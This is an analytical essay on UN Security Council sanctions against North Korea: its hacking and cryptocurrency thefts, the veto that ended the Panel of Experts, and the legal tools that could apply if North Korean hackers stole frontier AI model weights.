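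Only paragraph 22 of the draft resolution would have forbidden North Korea to hack anything, and it protected only the UN. The ban covered the Panel's unpublished messages and investigations, the communications of Council and committee members, and the Secretariat's confidential data. For everyone else's computers, the paragraph only called upon North Korea to follow the General Assembly's framework for responsible state behaviour in cyberspace, whose norms are voluntary. The drafters added this framework after the first drafts, partly to acknowledge the Assembly's work. Even if adopted in full, the text would not have ordered North Korea to stop robbing cryptocurrency exchanges. The drafters may have kept the ban narrow because many governments hack each other for intelligence and would not have wanted a general rule against it, though nobody gave that reason at the meeting.

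The entry on the Lazarus Group is the most detailed of the four. It dates the group to as early as 2007 and places it under the Reconnaissance General Bureau's 3rd Bureau. It then describes operations against several countries:

- In 2020 the group attacked critical infrastructure in India, as part of a campaign against the aeronautics and defence sectors.
- In the same year it went after German and Russian defence companies, and Russia's energy and information technology sectors.
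- During 2021 it made 350 separate attacks on one Japanese government institution.
- In April 2021 it used malware that can copy out files against a South African freight company.

None of these cases is a cryptocurrency theft, although the entry mentions "monetary heists" in general terms. The omission is odd because the group had just been linked to one of the largest thefts up to that time. Thieves took more than $600 million from the blockchain project Ronin on 23 March 2022, the day before the missile launch that led to the draft. Security Council Report lists that theft and the destructive 2014 attack on Sony Pictures among the attacks attributed to the group. The entry's examples mostly involve espionage, so the entry is the closest the Council has come to sanctioning the theft of information. That makes it more relevant to AI model weights than a case about stolen cryptocurrency would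 be.

The listing would have changed less than its length suggests, because the freeze on the parent agency arguably already covered the group. But it would have given banks and exchanges the group's name and 11 aliases to search for. It would also have committed the Council to the view that hacking is a reason to put someone on the list.

### What the veto says about hacking

Security Council Report found that the cyber language "appears to have enjoyed strong support" among members. That is probably weak evidence of what China and Russia thought, since they did not engage with the text at all. Only two of the fifteen countries that spoke at the meeting mentioned the cyber measures. Brazil's ambassador called them "important and innovative", and Japan's ambassador listed the "cyberdomain" alongside oil as a key area. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, and Russia's, Vassily Nebenzia, did not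 mention them, but neither did Linda Thomas-Greenfield of the United States, whose mission had proposed them, so we can't infer much from the silence.

The objections that China and Russia did raise don't apply well to the cyber parts. Both ambassadors warned of harm to ordinary people, Zhang from the loss of fuel and Nebenzia from shortages of medicine and consumer goods. But requiring North Korea to stay out of the UN's computers would not have deprived civilians of any of these. Nebenzia also said that new sanctions were a dead end "as a matter of principle", an objection that would apply to a freeze on the Lazarus Group but less easily to paragraph 22.

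Some evidence suggests that neither China nor Russia wanted to save these measures. According to Thomas-Greenfield, China would not have accepted anything on hacking in a presidential statement either. The Council's rules of procedure also let any member request a separate vote on part of a draft, unless the sponsor objects, but nobody requested one. However, Thomas-Greenfield's account gives only one side of a private negotiation, and the lack of a request may mean only that China and Russia wanted to reject the whole draft.

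Russia voted against a text that named its own defence and energy companies as victims, without commenting on that. So Moscow cared more about stopping the package than about those attacks. How Russia or China would vote on hacking alone is still unknown, because the United States has never put such a draft to a vote.

### Bybit and the monitoring team's report

In February 2025, hackers took $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor. Security Council Report's list of the Council's work on North Korea shows no meeting or draft about the theft. But the list is incomplete, since it also omits an open meeting on 7 May 2025. UN News' *DPR Korea ploughing ahead with nuclear and ballistic missile programme* (2025) reports that the UN official Mohamed Khiari urged renewed diplomacy towards denuclearization at that meeting.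 A Council discussion of Bybit therefore can't be ruled out, but there is no sign that one led to anything.

By then the Panel no longer existed. Eleven countries, including the United States, Britain and France, had set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to do similar work outside the UN. On 22 October 2025 the team published a report on North Korea's hacking and IT workers. According to Security Council Report's *November 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), the participating states said the report showed "deep connections" between organisations on the UN sanctions list and North Korea's cryptocurrency theft, fraudulent IT work and espionage. This is again the American legal argument that if listed organisations do the hacking, states already have a duty to act against them and don't need a new resolution that China or Russia could veto.

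The US diplomat Jonathan Fritz briefed UN member states on the report. In January 2026 the State Department said North Korea had stolen another $400 million in the three months since the report's release, bringing the total for 2025 to more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The Bybit theft alone would account for up to three-quarters of that. By these figures, North Korea stole about as much in 2025 as the United States had expected the 2017 export bans to cost it in a year.

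The team has had a harder time gaining acceptance in the Council. Security Council Report says several members feel the team lacks the legitimacy of a body the Council created, and has suggested that the team's members could admit more countries and explain their methods better. The Council's scheduled business on North Korea the following month was a closed discussion of the 1718 Committee's regular report.

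### Binance

Around 29 October 2026, hackers stole far more from the exchange Binance. Binance put its losses at around $6.3 billion, and on 31 October the FBI again blamed TraderTraitor. Constantin reported that an analyst at the blockchain firm TRM Labs had told Bloomberg that North Korea took roughly as much in one evening as in the previous six years combined. The sum is about twice the country's annual export earnings before the 2017 sanctions. If the size of a theft alone could unite the Council, this one should have had a good chance.

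As far as public reports show, Washington did not take the Binance theft to the Council. Its first request came from the FBI, which asked exchanges and other cryptocurrency businesses to block transactions with addresses it had listed (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). On the same Saturday, Trump said the United States would talk to North Korea if it turned out to be responsible (The Korea Times, *Trump says US will talk to N. Korea*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Trump was still open to meeting Kim Jong Un but that no meeting was scheduled. A government hoping for a summit has some reason to avoid a fight over new sanctions, though no official has given this as Washington's reason for holding back.

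Asked about further sanctions a week later, a State Department spokesperson said the department expected all UN members to enforce the existing ones and called "coordinated unilateral sanctions" a strong tool, according to The Korea Times' *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (2026). On 12 November the Justice Department announced that a court had authorised it to seize more than $1.2 billion of the stolen funds, according to Reddy's *US moves to disrupt North Korean crypto theft* (2026). That is about a fifth of the loss, and the United States did not need the Council's permission to pursue it.

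At a press conference on 2 November, a South Korean reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the FBI's accusation and Trump's remarks. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that the ministry was not aware of the situation, according to 孟 (2026), *朝鲜是全球最大加密货币交易所遭黑客攻击的幕后黑手？*. She did not defend North Korea or accept that it was to blame.

The Russian government does not seem to have commented publicly, but Chinese and Russian state media carried North Korea's denial. Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, called the accusation a "grave political provocation" and said her country had "issues to reconsider", according to Xinhua's *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist* (2026). *В КНДР отвергли обвинения в причастности ко взлому криптобиржи Binance* (Попов, 2026), from the Russian state broadcaster, also quoted her dismissing the FBI's claims as groundless nonsense. These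 stories are weak evidence of what either government thinks, because state media can report a denial without endorsing it. Britain and France had already taken a position on North Korean hacking in general through the monitoring team's report.

In late November, Security Council Report listed one item on North Korea for the month, another closed discussion of the 1718 Committee's regular report. News coverage of the theft mentions neither a Council meeting nor a draft resolution. It may be too early to judge, since the Council took even longer to respond to the nuclear tests of 2016, though in those cases the United States was negotiating a text. The committee was also poorly placed to add anyone to the sanctions list. As late as August 2026 it had no chair, because Council members could not agree on who should lead their committees that year.

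Even South Korea, a close American ally, was slow to commit itself on the Binance theft. On 5 November a unification ministry official said that the government had "not fully grasped the exact circumstances" and had not begun to discuss a response, according to The Korea Herald's *No talks yet on sanctions over N. Korea's alleged Binance theft* (2026). The foreign ministry was considering its own sanctions but had decided nothing. The FBI had named a culprit within days. Before 2024 the Panel could have examined that claim and reported to all 15 Council members, but no UN body is now assigned to do this.

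## What agreement on North Korea is left among the great powers since the veto?

The Council has put no new sanctions on North Korea since December 2017. The five permanent members can't agree on new ones, but they still formally accept the old ones, all of which remain in force. Even Russia asks the Council to change the sanctions instead of calling them void. In practice, though, some members may no longer treat them as rules they must follow. There is strong evidence that Russia imports North Korean ammunition, which the resolutions forbid, and its 2024 veto ended the UN's own monitoring of the sanctions. China has largely stopped saying in public that North Korea should give up its nuclear weapons.

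### How the Panel of Experts ended

The Council had renewed the Panel of Experts unanimously for 14 years when the mandate came up again in early 2024. On 26 February the United States circulated a draft to extend it to 30 April 2025, and members negotiated for a month. Twice Washington set a deadline for objections, and both times China and Russia objected. It then postponed a vote due on 22 March to allow more talks, which apparently produced no new text. Some of the proposals, as Security Council Report describes them, went well beyond the Panel's own work:

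| Proposal | From | Result in the final draft |
|---|---|---|
| All North Korea sanctions expire unless the Council renews them each year | Russia | Rejected; the Council says it is prepared to review the sanctions by April 2025 |
| No midterm report from the Panel | China | Report stays but becomes confidential, with an oral briefing for all UN members |
| 1718 Committee must endorse the Panel's report before the Council gets it | China | Rejected |
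| Committee reports to the Council every 120 days instead of every 90 | China | Accepted |
| Panel may report on single incidents, such as a missile launch | South Korea | Weakened to keeping the committee "informed" of breaches |

Russia proposed that the sanctions expire each year unless the Council voted to renew them, which would have let Russia or China end them all with a single veto. The sanctions currently have no end date, so the United States, Britain or France can preserve them by vetoing any resolution that lifts them. Washington instead offered a review that did not commit anyone to any changes. Malta's ambassador, Vanessa Frazier, nevertheless called the draft "a set of significant compromises" in *Security Council adoption of the mandate renewal* (2024), and most members would have been content to renew the mandate unchanged.

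When the Council voted on 28 March, thirteen members supported the draft, Russia vetoed it and China abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* records Russia's argument that the sanctions were losing their relevance and that the Panel published biased information and relied on newspaper headlines and poor photographs. The American representative said Russia cast the veto because the Panel had begun in the past year to report on Russia's own violations. The South Korean representative compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV" to avoid being caught.

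The timing favours the American explanation. Russia had supported the Panel as recently as 2023, and researchers at the Open Source Centre, a British non-profit, date the shipments of North Korean ammunition to Russia from the middle of that year. But Russia and China had been proposing sanctions relief since 2019, so Russia's complaint about the sanctions predates the shipments. Russia may have had both motives. Still, it asked for the sanctions to lapse, when it could have asked for better methods if it had only disliked how the Panel worked.

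China's abstention is weak evidence that it wanted the monitoring to continue. China's vote could not have saved the Panel once Russia had decided on a veto, and China had joined Russia in objecting to both earlier drafts. After the vote, its representative backed Russia's idea of a yearly review. China had won one change outright, a 120-day reporting cycle for the committee, but the veto blocked it and the committee still reports every 90 days. The Panel's mandate ended on 30 April 2024.

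### Monitoring without the UN

Eleven countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. The team had issued two reports by August 2026, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), whereas the Panel had reported twice a year. The first, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, and the second covered hacking and IT workers. The team's steering committee did not meet until February 2026. The team does have one advantage over the Panel, because no veto can end it.

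At an open Council meeting on 30 April 2026, Russia's representative said that the team had no legitimate international mandate and dismissed its reports as "fabrication and disinformation", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation/Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2026). China's representative did not mention the team, but said more generally that the Council should go beyond "pointing the finger and exerting pressure" and that the United States should stop making unjustified accusations against other countries.

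France had already given a legal answer at the same meeting, citing paragraph 41 of resolution 2270, which calls upon states to share what they know about breaches of the sanctions. China and Russia both voted for that resolution. The paragraph is a good defence of the team's right to publish, but it doesn't give the team the UN's authority, and France itself said the team was no substitute for the Panel. Russia is correct that the Council never gave the team a mandate, but that doesn't affect whether its findings are true. All 11 members are American allies or close partners, which probably makes it harder for the team to persuade anyone else than the lack of a mandate does.

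Liberia proposed a way around this in April. It asked the Council to create an interim verification body within six months, with the Secretariat's support and the power to gather evidence from governments, UN agencies and credible outside researchers. Such a body would have the legitimacy the team lacks, but Russia could veto its creation. Nothing suggests that the Council took up the proposal.

### What still works

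The sanctions need no renewal, so the Panel's end did not affect them. Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN under-secretary-general for political affairs, told the April meeting that they "remain in place" and that all countries must abide by them. Several elected members, including Colombia and Liberia, also stressed that the sanctions were binding.

The 1718 Committee still exists too, although it spent most of 2026 without a chair. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) attributes the deadlock over committee chairs to a dispute about Iran. The Council kept holding its quarterly closed discussions of the committee's work, with the president of the month expected to stand in for the missing chair. China held the presidency in May, so Security Council Report, in its *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), expected a Chinese diplomat to brief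 members on the sanctions against North Korea. This is only weak evidence that China has not given up on the sanctions system, because the presidency rotates automatically.

Adding names to the sanctions lists is harder. In December 2025 the United States asked the committee to list seven ships for carrying banned cargo. At the end of April they were still under review, although France said it was ready to consider them and Latvia supported listing them. Nobody at the meeting said which member was holding up the listing. The United States said it would nominate more ships within days.

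Members agree most on humanitarian exemptions. Denmark wants the committee to approve legitimate requests swiftly, Pakistan calls this one of the committee's critical functions, and Russia supports the exemptions but calls them entirely insufficient. Denmark also urged North Korea to let the UN and aid organisations back into the country, since permission to send medical equipment helps less when the people who would distribute it can't get in.

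The Council can also still meet. Six of its members, together with Japan and South Korea, requested the April session, and China and Russia took part. But the Council does little more than meet in response to missile tests, because China and Russia have blocked attempts to issue even a statement. Britain counted about 80 ballistic missile launches between the Panel veto and April 2026. On 29 October North Korea fired about ten more, which South Korea's presidential office called a breach of the Council's resolutions, according to iNews24's *靑, 北 탄도미사일 발사에 긴급안보회의* (2026).

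### What Russia does and what it says

The case that agreement has collapsed rests mainly on Russia's conduct. The Council's arms embargo forbids states to sell weapons to North Korea or buy weapons from it. The Open Source Centre found that Russian ships already under sanctions had carried between 8 and 11 million rounds of ammunition from North Korea to Russia since mid-2023. A South Korean public research institute estimates that North Korea had sent Russia 21,000 troops by December 2025, in four deployments. Security Council Report gives both figures. Britain told the Council that there were "more than 11,000" troops, so the number is uncertain, but Russia does not deny that they fought. It justifies their presence by Article 4 of the mutual defence treaty that the two countries signed in June 2024. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, however, a state's Charter obligations take precedence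 over those in any other treaty.

North Korea is shipping coal as well. James Byrne, who runs the Open Source Centre, showed the Council satellite images of five ships that had made eight trips to load coal or iron ore in North Korea between November 2025 and April 2026. Two of the ships still sailed under the Russian flag. One of them, the *Orion*, was at the port of Songnim in mid-April with its hatches open while the piles of coal beside it shrank. The Rajin exemption doesn't cover these shipments because it applies only to foreign coal. The Russian flags don't prove that the government in Moscow knew about the voyages, and the American representative said that such ships were sailing "most notably to China". Russia's representative attacked Byrne as a man embedded in the British military and political establishment, but did not dispute the images.

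Russia has gone less far in its statements. In March 2024 it said that the sanctions were losing their relevance, and in April 2026 it said that they were no longer relevant. It also told the Council that giving them no end date had been a "grave error". On 24 September 2026 the deputy foreign minister Andrei Rudenko repeated that Russia wanted a review of the open-ended sanctions, which he called inhumane, according to Vedomosti's *Россия выступает за пересмотр санкций ООН против КНДР* (2026).

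All of these are demands that the Council change its rules, and making them would be pointless if Russia thought the rules no longer bound anyone. At the April meeting its representative also said that military cooperation with North Korea "does not run counter to our international obligations". That is hard to reconcile with the arms embargo, but the representative was denying that Russia had broken the rules, not claiming that it could ignore them. Russia probably makes this distinction for practical reasons. Many banks, insurers and ports outside Russia still follow the UN lists, and only the Council can remove that obstacle for North Korea.

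Russia seems to have moved further on the purpose of the sanctions. Britain's representative complained in April that Russia had called North Korea's denuclearization "a closed issue". Russian officials had privately thought denuclearization impossible as early as 2017, so the change may be in their willingness to say so.

### Has China dropped denuclearization?

When China abstained in the vote on the Panel in March 2024, its representative said that the sanctions should serve the denuclearization of the peninsula. Since then, China has rarely used the word "denuclearization" in its statements about North Korea.

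| Date | Occasion | Denuclearization |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | China explains its abstention on the Panel | Given as a purpose of the sanctions |
| September 2025 | Kim Jong Un visits China | Absent from the statements |
| April 2026 | China speaks at the Council's open meeting | Absent |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi Jinping meet in Beijing | Reaffirmed, by the American account |
| June 2026 | Xi visits Pyongyang | Absent from state media reports |
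| December 2026 | Kim makes a state visit to Beijing | Absent from both countries' reports |

The State Department is the only source for the May entry. On 8 June, hours after Xi and Kim met in Pyongyang, it repeated that Trump and Xi shared the goal of denuclearizing North Korea, according to The Korea Times' *US State Dep't repeats Trump, Xi's shared goal of denuclearizing N. Korea* (2026). Xi may well have agreed to the goal in front of Trump and left it out in front of Kim, since each leader wanted to hear something different.

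The most recent omission came in the last week this account covers, when Kim visited China on 1 December. It was the first state visit there by a North Korean leader since 1982, according to Seiler (2026), in *Kim Jong-un's State Visit*. In Xinhua's official report, *Xi holds talks with Kim* (2026), Xi promised "firm support" for Kim's leadership and called for more trade and better cross-border infrastructure. The North Korean version emphasised that the two countries would jointly defend their sovereignty and security, according to The Korea Times' *Kim, Xi agree on jointly defending sovereignty, security in Beijing talks* (2026). When reporters asked the next day whether nuclear weapons had come up, China's foreign ministry said it had no further information and its position was unchanged.

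Summit reports are selective, and two governments celebrating their friendship have little reason to publish their disagreements, so the April speech to the Council is better evidence. It was a full statement of Chinese policy under the agenda item "Non-proliferation". China's representative spoke of "peace and stability" and a "political settlement" but did not mention denuclearization, at least in the English transcript. Pakistan, which is close to Beijing, explicitly supported denuclearization at the same meeting.

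China's official texts on North Korea have largely stopped mentioning denuclearisation, but China has not renounced the policy. Chen (2026), in *Has Beijing given up on a nuclear weapon-free Korean peninsula?*, reports that Beijing is playing the issue down because pressure on North Korea would probably only sour relations. An official in the South Korean president's office similarly argued that China could not recognise a nuclear North Korea without harming its own interests, including its wish to avoid a regional arms race. But the official warned that a long silence could come to look like "tacit acceptance" (*South Korea Says China Still Rejects North Korea as Nuclear Weapons State*, The Asian Age, 2026, from Reuters). That warning seems right, because after 15 months of omissions, the case that the policy survives rests heavily on the foreign ministry's statement that its position is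 unchanged.

The United States has softened its position on North Korea in one respect. In November 2026 it withheld support from the yearly UN resolution on human rights in North Korea for the first time in 21 years. *US declines to support UN resolution on North Korean human rights* (2026), by Jooheon Kim of NK News, reports that Washington objected to references to the International Criminal Court, which it had not done the previous year. But the South Korean official said that Washington still refused to negotiate with North Korea as a nuclear power.

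### The Iran vote

China and Russia's dispute with other Council members over UN monitoring appears to extend beyond North Korea. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an American draft to extend the mandate of a panel of experts on Iran for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The panel had never started work, because the Council had not approved the members the Secretary-General proposed a year earlier. Jennifer Locetta, the deputy US ambassador, described a wider effort to stop expert monitoring. She cited the North Korea veto, the end of the sanctions on Mali, and delayed or refused appointments of experts for Yemen and the Central African Republic, according to Newsday's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026).

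Locetta had an interest in describing the pattern as broadly as possible, but the comparison with 2024 does suggest a deeper split. China abstained on the North Korea panel in 2024 but vetoed this one, and the draft got two fewer votes. The dispute also left the 1718 Committee, which oversees the North Korea sanctions, without a chair. France has raised the possibility of a team for Iran like the one for North Korea, which would move more of the monitoring to governments that already agree with each other.

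However, Iran is a poor guide to what China would do about North Korea, for two reasons. The United States was at war with Iran, so voting for the panel would have meant helping one side during the fighting. China and Russia also had a legal argument that applied only to Iran. The Council had lifted its Iran sanctions under resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal and let the parties restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in September 2025. Russia says that this was illegal, that resolution 2231 then expired on 18 October 2025, and that the Council therefore has no Iran sanctions to monitor. France replied that the snapback had restored the old resolutions, including the one that provides for the panel, and that the Secretary-General had acknowledged this, as Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions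 panel in contentious session* (2026) reported.

The five permanent members therefore disagree about whether the Iran sanctions exist. In late October Russia was still disputing the legality of a Council meeting on Iran's nuclear programme, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet PressTV. Neither Russia nor China has made a comparable claim about the North Korea sanctions, and it would be difficult to make one, because those sanctions never had an expiry date and both countries voted for all ten resolutions that imposed them.

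## What could the Council lawfully do about stolen model weights?

If North Korean hackers copied the weights of a frontier AI model, the Council could build on the North Korea sanctions, which are still in force. They already bar states from supplying most of the chips, servers and expertise North Korea would need to use the model. They cover the copied file less well, because the drafters wrote nearly every rule to stop willing suppliers, and a theft doesn't involve one. The Council has the legal power to close most of that gap. Article 39 of the Charter lets it decide what threatens the peace, and in 2004 it imposed general rules on weapons on every state. It is less clear that new rules would help much once the hackers had the file.

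### Technology that could aid weapons programmes

Resolution 1718 requires states to stop certain technology from reaching North Korea. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2321 (2016)* restates this as a duty to prevent the "direct or indirect supply, sale or transfer" of anything that could contribute to nuclear, missile or other programmes for weapons of mass destruction. "Technology" is broad enough to include model weights, and the Council has banned software before, such as the programs for modelling rocket and drone aerodynamics listed in an annex to resolution 2321. A general AI model could fall under the ban even though it isn't designed for weapons work, because the test is only whether it "could contribute".

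The ban in resolution 1718 applies to technology that the Council or the 1718 Committee has put on a list. In March 2016, resolution 2270 added a catch-all clause for unlisted items. Pakistan's export control authority, SECDIV (2024), tells exporters that the clause covers "any item if the State determines that it could contribute" to the banned programmes. Each government can therefore decide whether an item is covered without the committee's consensus. The United States could decide that a model's weights are covered while China decides that they are not, and both would be complying with the resolution.

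Open-weight models make that decision awkward. If a stolen model could help weapons engineers, a somewhat weaker one that anyone can download probably could too. A government that applied the clause to the stolen model would have to explain why it lets companies publish the weaker one.

The larger gap is that a company whose weights are stolen hasn't supplied, sold or transferred them to anyone. There is a strained argument that a state must "prevent" even indirect transfers, and so breaks the rule if it lets a laboratory guard its weights badly. On that reading, the rule would fall most heavily on the victim's own government, and the United States would have little reason to argue for it.

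The UN Security Council can forbid North Korea to acquire something, as it did with refined fuel. In resolution 2397 it told states not to supply the fuel above the cap and added that North Korea "shall not procure such products". Resolution 1718 contains no matching order forbidding North Korea to acquire weapons technology. North Korea must give up its weapons programmes and stop all related activities, so using a stolen model to design a warhead would break the rules. It is much less clear that stealing the model, or using it to rob banks, would break them.

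### Expertise, machines and people

Resolution 2321 suspends scientific and technical cooperation with anyone North Korea officially sponsors, except for medical exchanges. A foreign laboratory that helped a North Korean institute run or retrain a stolen model would normally fall under this ban. But the exceptions are looser for AI than for rockets. In nuclear science, aerospace and advanced manufacturing, a project may go ahead only if the 1718 Committee decides it won't help the weapons programmes. In other fields, which would usually include AI, the cooperating state makes that judgement itself and only has to notify the committee beforehand.

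The rules on teaching are more relevant. Resolution 2270 required states to prevent specialised training of North Koreans that could help the nuclear programme or its delivery systems, including training in advanced computer simulation and related computer science. Resolution 2321 added several kinds of engineering, including electrical engineering. Neither rule stops North Koreans from teaching themselves with published papers or the stolen model.

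For hardware, the main rule is paragraph 7 of resolution 2397, which bans the supply of "all industrial machinery (HS codes 84 and 85)". Those customs chapters include computers and chips, and the codes are probably a better guide to what the Council meant than the word "industrial". China, the main supplier, seems to have read the ban as covering computers, since its computer sales to North Korea almost disappeared in 2018. A supplier could still argue that a server is not industrial machinery, since the paragraph doesn't mention computers or chips. The paragraph before it, on North Korea's exports, says simply "machinery", which gives that argument some support. Unlike the catch-all clause, paragraph 7 doesn't require anyone to show that a chip would help a weapons programme.

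Paragraph 8 of the same resolution requires states to send home North Koreans earning income in their jurisdiction. It would apply to a programmer in a Chinese city who earns money writing code for foreign clients and also hacks into laboratories. It would be harder to apply to a hacker who lives abroad as a student and earns nothing there, and it doesn't apply to a hacker in Pyongyang. The deadline for sending workers home passed in December 2019, but admitting new ones would defeat the paragraph's purpose, and resolution 2375 separately forbids new work permits.

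Hackers who can copy a model over the internet don't need to carry it on a disk, but a few rules would apply if someone did. States must inspect cargo bound for North Korea, which under resolution 2321 includes travellers' luggage. Under paragraph 20 of resolution 2397, states must seize banned items they find in inspections and may destroy them or make them unusable. An inspector could therefore wipe the disk if their government had decided that the weights were banned.

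### Resolution 1540 and Russia's objection

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, adopted in April of that year, comes closer to the problem of theft. It orders all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors, such as terrorists, by refusing such groups any support and passing laws that ban them from making, acquiring or using the weapons. Paragraph 3 also obliges states to control "related materials", which include technology on national control lists that could be used to design or produce the weapons. States must "account for and secure such items in production, use, storage or transport".

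The duty to secure technology falls on whoever holds it and applies before any theft. If a government put certain model weights on its control list because the model could help design a biological weapon, there would be a good case that resolution 1540 already required that government to make the developer protect them. The resolution doesn't specify whose control lists count, so another state with similar models could argue that it has no duty to protect their weights because they aren't on its own list.

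Using resolution 1540 against North Korea is harder. The resolution defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", and the Lazarus Group works for North Korea's main intelligence agency. The group might still qualify if no government can lawfully authorise what the Council has forbidden, but the Council has not clearly forbidden the theft. Although Chatham House expected the resolution to affect mainly non-state actors, paragraph 3 doesn't mention them, so its duty to secure technology should apply whether the thief is a terrorist or a state.

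In August 2017, after voting for resolution 2371, Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the Security Council that there was "no direct link" between resolution 1540 and the North Korean government's actions, and that references to resolution 1540 in the sanctions had to end. But eight months earlier, Russia had voted for resolution 2321, which describes states' duties under resolution 1540 as "complementary" to their duties on North Korea.

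Russia largely got its way. A late American draft of the next resolution, the UN Security Council's *United States of America* (2017), still cited resolution 1540 in its opening paragraph. The adopted text, resolution 2375, mentions 1540 only in a technical paragraph on disposing of seized goods, as does resolution 2397. The documents don't show who asked for the change, but Nebenzia had demanded it five weeks before the September vote.

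The dispute was about North Korea rather than resolution 1540 itself. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Council has extended the mandate of the committee that oversees the resolution until 30 November 2032. The permanent members therefore still share rules about securing dangerous technology, but Russia has objected to using them in this case.

### Voluntary norms and no treaty

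Outside the Council, the UN's main rules on hacking are voluntary. In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including all five permanent members, agreed on 11 norms for state conduct in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on every state to be guided by them. Under these norms, for example, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure and should respond to requests for help after an attack. The norms include no rule against copying a company's secrets.

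The most useful norm here is that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for "internationally wrongful acts" carried out with computers. A government that had been told a stolen model was on servers in its country would find it hard to do nothing and still claim to follow the norm. But it could question whether the theft was internationally wrongful, since states have never clearly outlawed spying. Also in 2015, G20 leaders agreed that no state should steal trade secrets by hacking to help its companies compete. North Korea is not in the G20, and it would probably want the model for other purposes.

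No treaty forbids a state from possessing an AI model, stolen or not. The UN convention against cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, requires its parties to make hacking a crime and help each other investigate. That could help countries prosecute a hacker who travels abroad, but it doesn't make the model illegal to own. For nuclear and chemical weapons, the Council can cite existing treaties. In the same speech in August 2017, Nebenzia called on North Korea to return to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Council members have no equivalent AI treaty that they could ask it to join.

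### An example with rented servers

Suppose hackers working for North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau copy a model's weights from an American company and load them onto servers rented from a hosting firm in a third country. They sign the contract through a front company they run with a local partner. One salaried North Korean programmer lives in the third country and maintains the system, while the others use it from Pyongyang.

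| Event | Most relevant rule | Who must act | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Order against "any other provocation", 2397, paragraph 2 | North Korea | The words follow missile launches and nuclear tests |
| Renting the servers | Asset freeze, 1718, paragraph 8(d) | Third country | Someone must link the customer to the bureau |
| Using the hardware | Machinery ban, 2397, paragraph 7 | Probably nobody | The servers never go to North Korea |
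| Running the front company | Joint venture ban, 2375, paragraph 18 | Third country | The North Korean partner is hidden |
| Maintaining the system | Duty to send workers home, 2397, paragraph 8 | Third country | Only applies to people earning income there |
| Sending a copy to Pyongyang | Catch-all clause, 2270 | Third country | It must decide that the model could aid the weapons programmes |

The asset freeze is the strongest of these. Besides blocking a listed body's bank accounts, states must ensure that their nationals, and anyone in their territory, do not make funds or economic resources available to it. The bureau is listed, and the freeze also covers people and firms acting for it. Resolution 2270 defines economic resources to include intangible assets that could be used to obtain money, goods or services. Time on a powerful server plausibly qualifies, though a hosting firm might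 argue that it sells a service rather than providing an asset. If an American company owned the firm, the United States would also have to act.

UN resolutions bind the third country's government, which needs a domestic law to make the hosting firm comply. A firm that believes its customer is an ordinary start-up has no reason to cut it off until someone presents evidence. The Council has made such evidence easier to get for shipping. Under paragraph 10 of resolution 2397, a state that suspects illicit North Korean cargo can request shipping information from other states, which must reply promptly. States have no such duty to share server logs or customer records.

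If everything worked, the third country would shut down the account, freeze any prepaid balance, close the front company and send the programmer home. The hackers would still have the file and could rent servers in another country, where investigators would have to identify them again.

### What new measures could achieve

The weakest new measure would be a presidential statement. It could name North Korea as the thief, condemn the theft, and ask but not require states to look for the model on servers in their territory. It might still help in the example above, because a government could hardly say it had heard only an American accusation once the Council had issued a statement. The statement could also prompt the committee to use the existing rules, as a presidential statement did in 2009.

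Listing the hackers would go a little further. The Council could name them, their aliases and their front companies in an annex to a resolution, or the 1718 Committee could list them. A resolution might be easier if some members were willing to abstain, since the committee works by consensus. As with the Lazarus Group listing proposed in 2022, the main benefit would be giving hosting firms specific names to check against their customers. Hackers can replace a front company quickly, so the list would need frequent updates.

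The Council or the committee could also list the technology. In resolution 2375 the Council told the committee to add items and update its lists every twelve months. The committee acted quickly in 2017, adding 32 items with civilian and military uses, from boxes for radioactive material to flash X-ray machines, according to AP. It then issued a second list, of technology related to conventional arms, in the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1718 (2006)* (2017), dated 2 October, three weeks after the resolution. The yearly updates seem to have stopped there. In November 2025 that list was still the newest entry in the UN Security Council's *Lists of Items Prohibited for Export to and Import from The Democratic*.

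Changes to the UN lists affect national law. After resolution 2321, China's commerce ministry published its own ban on the dual-use items, as NK News reported, and Pakistan's order refers exporters to the UN lists. If the committee listed the stolen weights, states would also have to stop their people from buying the weights from North Korea or providing training or services connected with them. That would cover a foreign engineer who adapts the model and a criminal group that wants to buy a copy. The entry would have to describe the stolen model narrowly or exempt published models. Otherwise, every company that releases an open-weight model might be supplying North Korea with a banned item.

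A duty to deny computing power would address the weakest points in the example. The Council could forbid anyone to provide computing to North Korea or to people acting for it, wherever the servers are. The IT clause in the 2022 draft would not have done this, because it covered buying IT services from North Korea, not selling them to it. The Council could also require states to make hosting firms check who is renting large numbers of AI chips, and to answer each other's requests for records, as they already must for shipping.

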